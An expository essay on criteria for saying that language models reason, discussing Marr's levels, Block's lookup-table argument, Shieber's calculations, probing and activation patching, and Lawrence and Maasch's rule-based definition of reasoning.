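# Behavioral, algorithmic and mechanistic criteria for saying that a language model reasons

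## Three things people may mean when they say a model reasons

People have argued for years about whether large language models reason. Part of the argument is about facts, such as how often a model gets things right and what happens inside it on the way to an answer, but much of it is about what the word "reason" means. Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons, because one cares only about the answers and the other wants them to come from a certain kind of procedure. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that researchers who don't clarify words like "reasoning" risk talking past one another.

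The technical literature does not settle the meaning either. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed influential papers and found their definitions unclear. For example, a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang defines reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, but also includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. Højer objects that researchers now say a model reasons when its output is written as steps, whatever process produced them.

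### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. To produce a whole text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers train the model for this task, called next-token prediction, by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, to improve its predictions on enormous amounts of text. Further training then turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions and holds a conversation.

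Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the numbers for one token depend on those for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, are computed anew for every input.

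A language model makes each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can perform in sequence during a pass is also fixed. It can continue a longer computation by writing down partial results, because whatever it writes becomes part of its input on the next pass. A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Millière and Buckner report that reasoning models consistently outperform ordinary ones on reasoning tasks. But the name describes how developers trained the model and does not show that it reasons in any particular sense.

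### Marr's three levels

Psychologists and neuroscientists had a similar problem with brains long before language models existed. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued in his book *Vision* that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, we explain what a machine does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Anyone who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent zero. Marr points out that these conditions mathematically define addition.

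The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the machine uses. A cash register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column goes past nine. The steps would differ in detail with binary numerals, and addition would be much harder with Roman numerals. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm.

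For Marr, the levels constrain each other only loosely, since many algorithms can perform the same task and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that these are levels of analysis, meaning different questions about the same system. The levels do not run from small parts up to the whole machine. Bechtel and Shagrir also complain that most commentators remember that the computational level covers what a system computes but forget that it also covers why.

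In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the task a model is trained to do, which is the one thing that is well understood about these systems. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought not to matter. Researchers found this effect when they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which is no harder to count to but appears less often in writing. At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues propose studying models as psychologists study people, by inferring hidden representations and processes from patterns of error or judgments of similarity. They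 place the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that accounts for most of the model's behavior on one task.

### The three criteria

A criterion for reasoning is a condition that a system must meet to count as reasoning, whereas Marr's levels are ways of explaining a system. Most of the dispute over whether language models reason concerns three such criteria.

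According to the behavioral criterion, a system reasons if its outputs are right across a wide enough range of inputs, however they are produced. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this view. It treats some reasoning as behavior that does not require understanding, but adds that reasoning without understanding stays brittle.

Under the stricter algorithmic criterion, a system reasons only if it reaches its answers by the right kind of procedure, such as applying general rules step by step. Proponents disagree about which procedures qualify. One candidate, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is a procedure that works the same way whatever its subject matter. For example, a reasoner can conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", regardless of what P and Q are about. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" does not meet this standard,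 because it depends on having learned that phrase.

Reasoning can also mean a kind of search, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines it. The system moves through intermediate states, and its current state determines both what it does next and whether it stops. By this definition, a procedure that runs the same fixed sequence of operations on every input is not reasoning, however many steps it has.

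Under the mechanistic criterion, a system reasons only if it has internal states that both represent the intermediate steps and cause the answer. A state that represents a step doesn't meet the criterion if it has no effect on the answer.

Some philosophers require more than any of this. Paul Boghossian, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If that requires beliefs, then whether language models reason depends on whether they have beliefs, which is a separate dispute and equally hard to settle.

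### Three programs that add

The differences are easier to see in a toy case, adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million possible pairs, and three quite different programs can add every pair correctly.

The table program is a lookup table, a stored list of a million entries that pairs each possible input with an output. Given 347 and 285, it finds the entry for that pair and prints the stored number, 632, without calculating anything.

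The column program uses the school method. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Then it adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1 again. Finally, it adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, and prints 632.

The partial-rules program has many heuristics, simple rules that each cover only some inputs or only narrow down the answer. To add 347 and 285, it uses one rule that a number in the 340s plus a number in the 280s gives a sum from 620 to 638, and another that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives a sum ending in 2. Only 622 and 632 fit both rules. A third rule is that if two numbers leave remainders of 5 and 6 when divided by 9, as 347 and 285 do, their sum leaves a remainder of 2. Since 622 leaves 1 and 632 leaves 2, the program prints 632.

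This always works because the range rule and the last-digit rule leave at most two candidates, and these are ten apart, so their remainders on division by 9 differ. The whole program needs 10,000 range rules, 100 last-digit rules and 81 remainder rules, none of which can give a sum alone.

By the behavioral criterion the three programs stand or fall together. Somebody who judges by answers must either grant that the table program reasons a little or reply that a million sums is too narrow a range to count. Widening the range helps less than it seems to. The table program has no entry for 4,000 plus 12, but a bigger table would, and then the tie is back. (The philosopher Ned Block took this to its limit with an imaginary machine that holds whole conversations by lookup.)

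The algorithmic criterion excludes the table program. Most versions of the criterion include the column program, but a version that requires what Nwadike and colleagues call search would exclude it if it always works through exactly three columns and then stops, because that is a fixed sequence. The partial-rules program is harder to classify. It follows rules that hold generally within their limits, but nothing in it resembles a method anyone would teach. Whether it meets the criterion depends on how strictly "a procedure of the right kind" is defined.

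The column program meets the mechanistic criterion because it has an internal state, the carried digit, that stands for a step and affects the result. Changing the first carried 1 to 0 makes the program print 622. The table program has no such state between question and answer. The partial-rules program has intermediate states, including a range and a last digit, that also cause its answer. It passes if any meaningful steps count, but fails if the steps have to be those of column addition. An advocate of the mechanistic criterion therefore has to specify which steps count, not just that something is going on inside.

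### Why the criteria do not match Marr's levels

The behavioral, algorithmic and mechanistic criteria do not correspond neatly to Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. The behavioral criterion is a poor fit for the computational level, and the mechanistic criterion is a poor fit for the implementational level.

An account at the computational level explains both what a system computes and why. The behavioral criterion concerns only what the system computes, so a program that matched addition on every pair of numbers by luck would meet it.

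The mismatch at the implementational level matters more. That level concerns physical parts, and hardly anyone in this debate thinks that reasoning requires particular ones, such as a certain make of chip. The mechanistic criterion requires intermediate states that play a certain role, and many kinds of hardware could supply them. On Bechtel and Shagrir's account, the algorithmic level describes this kind of organization, which quite different parts can share.

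Researchers also collect evidence about circuits mostly to infer an algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, presents circuit analysis as a way to identify the "internal algorithms" behind a model's behavior. Ku and colleagues classify circuits as implementation, but they grant that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the study of a network's inner workings at the implementational level, but describes how it and experiments with prompts both help identify, at the algorithmic level, the processes a model uses. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also sorts this research by Marr's levels, but describes the sorting as rough.

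An earlier version of Marr's framework included a level that would have suited the mechanistic criterion better. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". His 1982 book omits that level and lists only the other three.

The algorithmic and mechanistic criteria are therefore similar but distinct. The partial-rules program can satisfy the mechanistic criterion and fail the algorithmic one. The reverse may also happen. A model that does column addition in its chain of thought, one digit per line, arguably follows the right procedure even if no activation inside it represents the whole series of steps.

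### Criterion and evidence

A criterion for reasoning is what must be true of a system for it to count as reasoning, and evidence is what people use to judge whether a system meets that criterion. People easily confuse the two, partly because words like "behavioral" and "mechanistic" can describe either.

Suppose an adding machine's wrong answers are always too low by exactly 10 or 100. We can infer, without opening the case, that it is probably dropping carries. This evidence is behavioral, but it bears on the algorithmic criterion. Much of cognitive psychology similarly uses errors and reaction times to infer processes that nobody can see. So a skeptic who asks a model trick questions may be looking for signs of the procedure it uses, and need not think that reasoning consists in giving right answers.

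Nwadike and colleagues use search as their criterion for reasoning and treat a model's written steps only as evidence of it. They illustrate the distinction with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech reduced other people's access to his reasoning but not his ability to reason. They accept that a model's reasoning could likewise take place entirely inside it, but still recommend judging models by their written steps, largely because companies often keep weights and activations private.

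Behavioral evidence can fail to show which process produced the behavior. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. Researchers then tried to reproduce the volunteers' behavior with three kinds of computer model: one updated probabilities, one strengthened associations between symptoms and diseases, and one tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects once the researchers added suitable assumptions, such as memories that fade with time. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that people whose behavior fits logic may not be applying rules of inference in their heads, because logic may describe the problem they are solving without describing how they solve it.

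The three models matched on one task, so a high score on a single kind of test is weak evidence about the procedure a model uses. Behavior can still be useful evidence, since a different task might have revealed differences between the models.

Evidence about a system's internals can be hard to interpret. As Cooper and Peebles note about brains, one region may serve several functions and one function may involve several regions, so activity in a region does not show which process is running. Even a complete account of the internals would leave the choice of criterion open. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about model internals undermine the view that models merely imitate, but only in combination with a theory of what understanding is. Likewise, an engineer could trace every operation of the partial-rules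 program and still not know whether to call it reasoning, because the answer depends on what counts as reasoning.

### Probing and activation patching

Two techniques supply most of the evidence about what happens inside a model.

Probing means reading information out of a model's internal activations, for instance with a trained classifier. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. Researchers collect sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the subject's number from those activations alone. If the classifier also succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the activations carry information about number.

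But this shows only that the information is present. While the table program runs, it holds both input numbers in memory, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out from their digits whether the sum involves a carry, even though the program itself never carries. Probes can also detect something other than what they were trained to detect. Millière and Buckner cite tests in which probes trained to detect whether statements were true did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

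To show that a model uses information, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another run and check whether the output changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the usual setup. The model shows the behavior of interest in a clean run but not in a corrupted run, which uses an altered input. The experimenter copies one internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behavior returns.

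The column program can stand in for a model. In the clean run it adds 347 + 285 and gets 632. In the corrupted run it adds 341 + 285 and gets 626, with no carry out of the units column. If we copy the carry from the clean run into the corrupted run, the program prints 636. The last digit still comes from the corrupted input, but the tens digit changes from 2 to 3, its value in the clean run. This shows that the carry has a causal effect on the tens digit, which probing alone could not establish.

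With a real model the measure is usually finer than a changed digit. One common choice is the gap between the scores the model gives to two possible next tokens. Experimenters can then express the result as a fraction:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behavior. The value can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model the opposite way.

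A single successful patch is only modest evidence. It shows that a state matters on these inputs, not that the experimenter is right about what the state represents. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a strong case for a circuit combines several results: patching the circuit restores the behavior, disabling it destroys the behavior, replacing it with a simpler circuit preserves the behavior, and the effects hold on examples that weren't used to find the circuit. Experimenters should also patch in unrelated states as a control. If those restore the behavior just as well, the original result is very weak evidence.

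## Can behavior alone show reasoning? The philosophical arguments

### Turing's test

The most famous proposal to judge a machine purely by its behavior came from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he began with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately gave it up. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which Turing thought absurd.

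Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. In the simpler version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

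Turing treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He conceded that a machine might play badly because it thought so differently from us, but said this objection need not worry us if a machine played well. He meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, not to define thinking. But Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that a replacement must be relevant to the original question. If the proposed test were calculating square roots, we would want to know what that had to do with thinking. Philosophers have therefore kept asking whether a machine that passes Turing's test must be intelligent.

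### Block's improved version

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave the best-known argument that a system that behaves intelligently need not be intelligent. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, so the argument applies to reasoning too. He first repairs the behavioral view, so that his objection doesn't depend on faults a defender could easily fix.

One fault is the reliance on a human judge. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. The program had only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges can also be too strict and mark down an intelligent machine for its mechanical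 style. Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that we can define "sensible" replies in purely behavioral terms.

Another fault is that a system may answer well by luck or because the questions are easy. Block therefore requires sensible replies to anything the other party might say, whether or not they say it. Because someone who is paralyzed or playing dumb can still think, he requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, even if it is never used. The improved behavioral criterion defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

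### The machine that stores every conversation

Block then describes a machine that meets this standard but, he argues, has no intelligence at all. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) credits Claude Shannon and John McCarthy with first sketching the idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

People can type only a limited amount in an hour, using a finite set of characters, so the number of different hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who go through all these conversations and keep every one in which the second party's replies are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

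The machine stores the resulting list. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one of those and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine's behavior is perfect because the programmers prepared for every possible remark. A trick question, a change of subject or a request to explain an earlier answer is somewhere on the list, followed by a sensible reply. The machine can also handle questions about the latest news, since the programmers can model someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, is intelligent but hasn't heard it. If the test lasts two hours, the programmers can make a longer list.

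The machine is therefore intelligent by the improved behavioral definition, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and the machine only looked it up. He compares it to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who contributes nothing to the games, however brilliant they are.

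Block answers the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers by arguing that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, much as we do even if we owe ours to our parents. He also thinks the machine that uses the list would be just as stupid if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its information processing would still be as elementary as processing can be.

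The argument's two premises are that the machine can respond sensibly to anything and that it is not intelligent. The first is true by construction. The second is a judgment about an imaginary case, and a determined behaviorist could deny it, but would then have to accept the implausible claim that a list with a search function can think. Another way to resist the argument is to ask Block what he would say if people turned out to work like this too. He admits that he isn't sure, but likens the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?"

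### Could such a table exist?

Block's machine is a very large lookup table. A conversation of 1,000 characters lasts about a minute. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings of that length. Most are gibberish, but the number is still enormous without them. Block considers an estimate that starts from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour-long test contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

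Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be before such a table becomes physically impossible. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits, and he allows for 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each added character. That number passes 10²⁰⁰ at around 670 characters, or 140 words, so no physically possible machine could store a table covering even a minute of open conversation.

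Block thinks it makes no difference whether anyone could build the machine. The behavioral definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it. A defender might amend the definition to require sensible replies produced without an explosion in storage or search. But Block points out that this adds a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has agreed that behavior is not all that matters.

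Block seems to be right about the definition, and Shieber grants the point. But physical impossibility matters when we ask what we can infer from a real machine's good behavior. Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible conversations. By Shieber's calculation, its chance of handling more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations is less than about 1 in 10²⁷. Success on that scale would show a general capacity, and that capacity couldn't come from a complete table, because the table wouldn't fit inside the universe. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, not to have proved that passing the test is enough for intelligence.

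This calculation has two practical limits. First, Shieber's sample is random, whereas real testers tend to ask common questions. A machine that stored answers to those could do much better on them than on a random sample, which is why it matters so much whether models have memorized their training data. Second, the calculation assumes a wide range of possible inputs. The table program for addition would fit easily on a phone, so perfect scores on such sums don't rule it out.

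### The Martians

Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He uses another thought experiment to show that this view isn't a prejudice in favor of human brains.

Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, and that psychologists then discover their minds work quite differently from ours. He illustrates this kind of difference with two designs for a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. One design applies rules directly to the English. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent because of differences like these.

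Block's view avoids chauvinism because it disqualifies at least one kind of process without requiring any particular kind. The conversation machine supports only this claim, which is much weaker than the claim that only one kind of process qualifies. Block says that the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more. He thinks he doesn't have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition to offer.

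So Block's argument doesn't support denying that language models reason merely because they process information differently from humans. Anyone who denies it would need to show that the difference matters, as it does with the stored list. His argument excludes the table program for addition, but it doesn't settle the case of the partial-rules program or the general question of which procedures the algorithmic criterion should accept. Some researchers have tried to answer that question with formal definitions, and they call systems that only appear to reason "reasoning zombies".

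### Three defenses of behavior

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example actually supports a version of behaviorism. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he adds that what happens inside may be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

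For this reply to work, the machine's behavior must differ in some way from a person's, and Block had already considered some possible differences. One is that the list must eventually run out, while a person could in principle go on talking. Block answers that people die, and that anyone who says people could continue if they had unlimited memory and never got bored is already theorizing about their inner mechanisms. Testing more than typed conversation does not obviously help either. Block argues that a robot could store a response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs, provided that its senses can register only finitely many different things, like a camera with a fixed number of black and white dots. It is hard to see what flaw would remain, because the programmers could have edited out any flaw we can describe in the replies.

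In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie defend a behavioral view on different grounds. They argue that people learn to reason partly by imitating others, and often use methods whose principles they don't fully understand. A reasoning model imitates the steps of someone thinking through a problem, corrects itself using what it has already written, and can arrive at new information. Kempt and Lavie count this as reasoning, though only as a subset of human reasoning.

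They probably would not count Block's machine as reasoning. They describe reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through "one's own intellectual capacity", and the machine only retrieves what its programmers wrote. They also emphasize how a reasoning model uses its earlier output, which is part of how it gets its answers. Despite their phrase "purely behavioral", their position seems closer to Block's attitude to the Martians than to the view that only answers matter.

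Rapaport (2026) offers a third defense in *Has AI Succeeded?*, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking competition, in which the winner depends partly on the judges' tastes. Credulous judges take a pleasant conversation at face value, while incredulous experts probe for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks that language models have satisfied many credulous judges but have not won general acceptance from incredulous ones. Both kinds of judge see only the output, so their verdict does not depend on how a system passes.

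This is a reasonable account of how people come to trust a chatbot, and whether they trust it has consequences however it works. But it doesn't establish whether the chatbot reasons. A credulous and an incredulous judge can reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and their disagreement doesn't show which of them is right. Rapaport also says that he is not a behaviorist and that internal processing matters to cognitive science. His objections to current models include one about their internal structure, that they lack a "reasoning module".

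### Has AI repeated psychology's mistake?

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, thinks that the field has relied on output for far too long. Most people regard Turing's change of question as a practical simplification, but Konigsberg argues that it was also a commitment about what counts as evidence. AI researchers inherited that commitment when they built benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to compare models. Psychology made a similar commitment in 1913, when John B. Watson declared that it should study only observable behavior. The restriction made psychology more rigorous, but it left researchers unable to explain much of what people do. In 1958, for example, Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a "wug", and they correctly called two of them "wugs". They had never heard the word before, so they must have been applying a mental rule, which strict behaviorists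 could not include in their explanations.

Konigsberg's main argument starts from the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same output, as in the three models of medical diagnosis. A language model might solve a math problem by combining general principles, recalling a similar problem from its training data, or using a superficial cue in the wording. Whether it reasoned depends on which of these it did, but we can't tell that from a benchmark score. Turing had replied to such doubts that we can't inspect other people's minds either. Konigsberg answers that we would have to infer a machine's reasoning from behavior alone, whereas we also know that other people have nervous systems and childhoods like ours and share our evolutionary history.

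Konigsberg proposes that researchers stop treating a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as proof of reasoning, and look for evidence about the processes behind the score. Konigsberg also wants them to form theories of how different mechanisms would fail, and to track how a model's abilities develop during training.

Konigsberg's warning about scores is sound, but it goes too far to say that tests of inputs and outputs cannot, even in principle, distinguish between mechanisms. Konigsberg describes a case in which psychologists did so. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one object in their minds. Konigsberg also counts tests that reword a problem as evidence about process, although those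 tests record only a model's answers. The objection applies to inferring a mental ability from a score alone, so well-designed behavioral tests can still help distinguish between mechanisms.

### Beliefs and intentionality

Kasprowicz, in *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, reports on a workshop in Aachen, Germany, on whether something without beliefs can reason. Human reasoners start from beliefs and revise them. A related worry is that a system's output may not be about anything if the system lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. Rapaport says that language models have nothing we could call a belief, while Kempt and Lavie regard intentionality as useful but optional for some kinds of reasoning. Requiring beliefs would probably exclude Block's machine, but we would then need a test for who has beliefs. If that test is behavioral, Block's machine would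 pass it, because it would say everything a believer would say.

### What survives

Block's argument defeats the behavioral criterion as a definition of reasoning, however wide the range of inputs, at least for anyone who agrees that a stored list cannot reason. At the Aachen workshop, according to Kasprowicz, the philosopher Markus Pantsar suggested robustness, meaning consistently high performance in varied circumstances, as a criterion for reasoning. Block's machine would be as robust as possible, so robustness is better used as evidence of reasoning than as a definition. Pantsar also complains, fairly, that people take a model's mistakes as proof that it can't reason but treat human mistakes as normal.

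The argument does not establish the algorithmic or the mechanistic criterion. One could accept it and still place only a very weak condition on process, holding that a system reasons if it answers a wide range of questions correctly by any means other than looking up the answers.

Language models can meet this weak condition. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's reasoning, that is enough for a complete table of conversations about 44 characters long, or roughly nine words. A model that talks sensibly about unfamiliar subjects for an hour is therefore not Block's machine. It might still resemble a smaller machine that Block also imagined, which has a modest store of prepared conversations and uses ELIZA-style tricks for everything else. The size of the universe does not rule that out. To do so, researchers need tests that such a machine would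 fail, or they need to examine what happens inside the model.

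## Formal definitions that demand exact application of rules

Block's argument excludes a stored list but leaves open which processes count as reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, propose that a system reasons when it applies rules exactly. They complain that AI researchers often report progress in reasoning without defining it, so nobody can check whether their tests measure it. They want a definition precise enough to program that covers both neural networks and older systems with handwritten rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), gives the definition in detail.

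### Beliefs, evidence and rules

At each step t, the system is in a state with three parts:

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

B stands for beliefs, the conclusions the system has reached. E stands for evidence, information from outside the system. R is the set of rules the system can use. "Belief" is a technical term here that covers even the symbols on a simple computer's tape, so using the definition does not require settling whether machines believe anything.

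A local rule, r, turns beliefs and evidence into new beliefs. A meta rule, m, revises the rules themselves, which allows for learning. At each step the system takes in any new evidence and applies one rule of each kind from its current set:

Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = m(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

Reasoning consists in repeating this update, though a single round is enough.

Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", makes a simple example. Suppose the evidence consists of three statements: today is Monday; if today is Monday, the museum is closed; if the museum is closed, its café is closed. The system starts with no beliefs. Its local rule is to find every pair of statements of the form "X" and "if X then Y" among its beliefs and evidence, and to add Y to its beliefs. Its meta rule leaves the rules unchanged. The beliefs then develop as follows:

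B₀ = { }

B₁ = {the museum is closed}

B₂ = {the museum is closed, the café is closed}

The system can form a belief about the café only in the second step, because that step uses the first step's result, that the museum is closed. Lawrence and Maasch also describe a stopping rule, which here could end the process once the system has a belief about the café, and a selector, which chooses among the rules when there are several. They treat both as parts of the reasoner, which has a goal, rather than as parts of reasoning itself.

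### Validity and soundness

In this framework, a step is valid if it results from applying a rule in the current set to the contents of the current state. A valid step is sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are true by some outside standard. If today is really Tuesday, the system's conclusion about the café is valid but not sound.

Logicians use "valid" differently. By the standard definition, given in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), a rule is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. This excludes the fallacy of inferring "today is Monday" from "if today is Monday, the museum is closed" and "the museum is closed", since the museum might be closed for repairs. Lawrence and Maasch's definition depends on how a step was derived rather than whether it preserves truth, so if a system has that fallacy among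 its rules and applies it correctly, they have to count the step as valid. They can only call it unsound, on the grounds that the rule is false.

These definitions also require a system to execute its rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A system that usually infers Q from "P" and "if P then Q", but fails when the sentences are long, is not applying modus ponens. The definitions allow uncertainty if the rule itself deals with it. Bayes' rule, for example, is a formula for revising a probability in light of new data, and a system that follows it exactly reasons validly, even if the result is biased.

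It can be hard to tell inexact execution of a good rule from exact execution of a bad one. Suppose an adding program uses the school method but randomly drops a carry in one sum out of fifty. We could say that it applies the school method inexactly, or that it exactly applies the rule "use the school method, but drop a carry with probability 1/50". The definition doesn't determine which description is right until somebody specifies the rule the program is supposed to follow. Lawrence and Maasch leave this to researchers, and provide a checklist for defining a system's rules and explaining how it executes them exactly.

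### Reasoning zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves as if it were conscious but experiences nothing. In *What is reasoning?*, a web page about their work, Lawrence and Maasch define a reasoning zombie as a system that superficially behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that validity requires. Such a system might say that a café is closed and give a convincing explanation, when it had only guessed or repeated something it had memorized.

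A perfect zombie would behave just like a true reasoner in all circumstances. Lawrence and Maasch consider such a zombie purely theoretical, but they believe that imperfect ones already exist and that researchers can often tell them apart from reasoners by experiment. They don't claim to settle whether today's reasoning models are zombies.

### Random choice of rules

The definition doesn't restrict how a system chooses its rules. Suppose we give the museum system a second rule, which joins any two statements with "and", and let it choose between the two rules by tossing a coin. It may waste many steps on conclusions such as "today is Monday and today is Monday", but every step is still valid. Lawrence and Maasch accept this, and add that the process would remain valid even if a selector chose rules with the aim of doing harm, or always chose a rule that changes nothing.

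Someone who picks legal chess moves at random is still playing chess, though very badly. Lawrence and Maasch follow the philosopher John Broome, for whom reasoning is correct if rationality permits it, even if rationality doesn't require it. They think selecting rules may involve intelligence and creativity, while applying them takes only rigor. One advantage of this view is that two people with conflicting moral principles can both reason validly about the same case.

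Defining reasoning as exact rule application leaves out much of what people admire in a good reasoner, such as knowing which step to take next. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search, which makes that choice central. Lawrence and Maasch object to search-based definitions in general, arguing that some reasoning involves no search because only one rule applies at each step. They quote the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote that search is about discovery and reasoning is about proof. A system could meet either definition and fail the other, so the two are different versions of the algorithmic criterion.

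### Can anything be a rule?

A more serious problem is that almost any function may serve as a rule. Lawrence and Maasch mention formulas, algorithms, policies and decision boundaries, and allow systems to learn their rules from data. One pass through a neural network is also a function, so we can call the prompt "evidence", the tokens written so far "beliefs", and the whole network, together with the method for picking a token, a single local rule. The computer carries out the network's arithmetic faithfully on every pass, so on this reading every language model always reasons validly and none can be a zombie.

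Lawrence and Maasch come close to accepting this in an appendix, where they apply their definition to a very simple language model. It predicts each word from the previous word alone, using counts of how often word pairs occur in a collection of text. If "the" appears 100 times and "the cat" 12 times, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.12 after "the", and it outputs "cat" if no other word has a higher probability. They call this valid probabilistic reasoning because the model applies its rules of probability exactly. The reasoning would remain valid even if the resulting text were false. They describe large language models as a more complex case of next-token prediction, but do not say outright that these models also reason validly.

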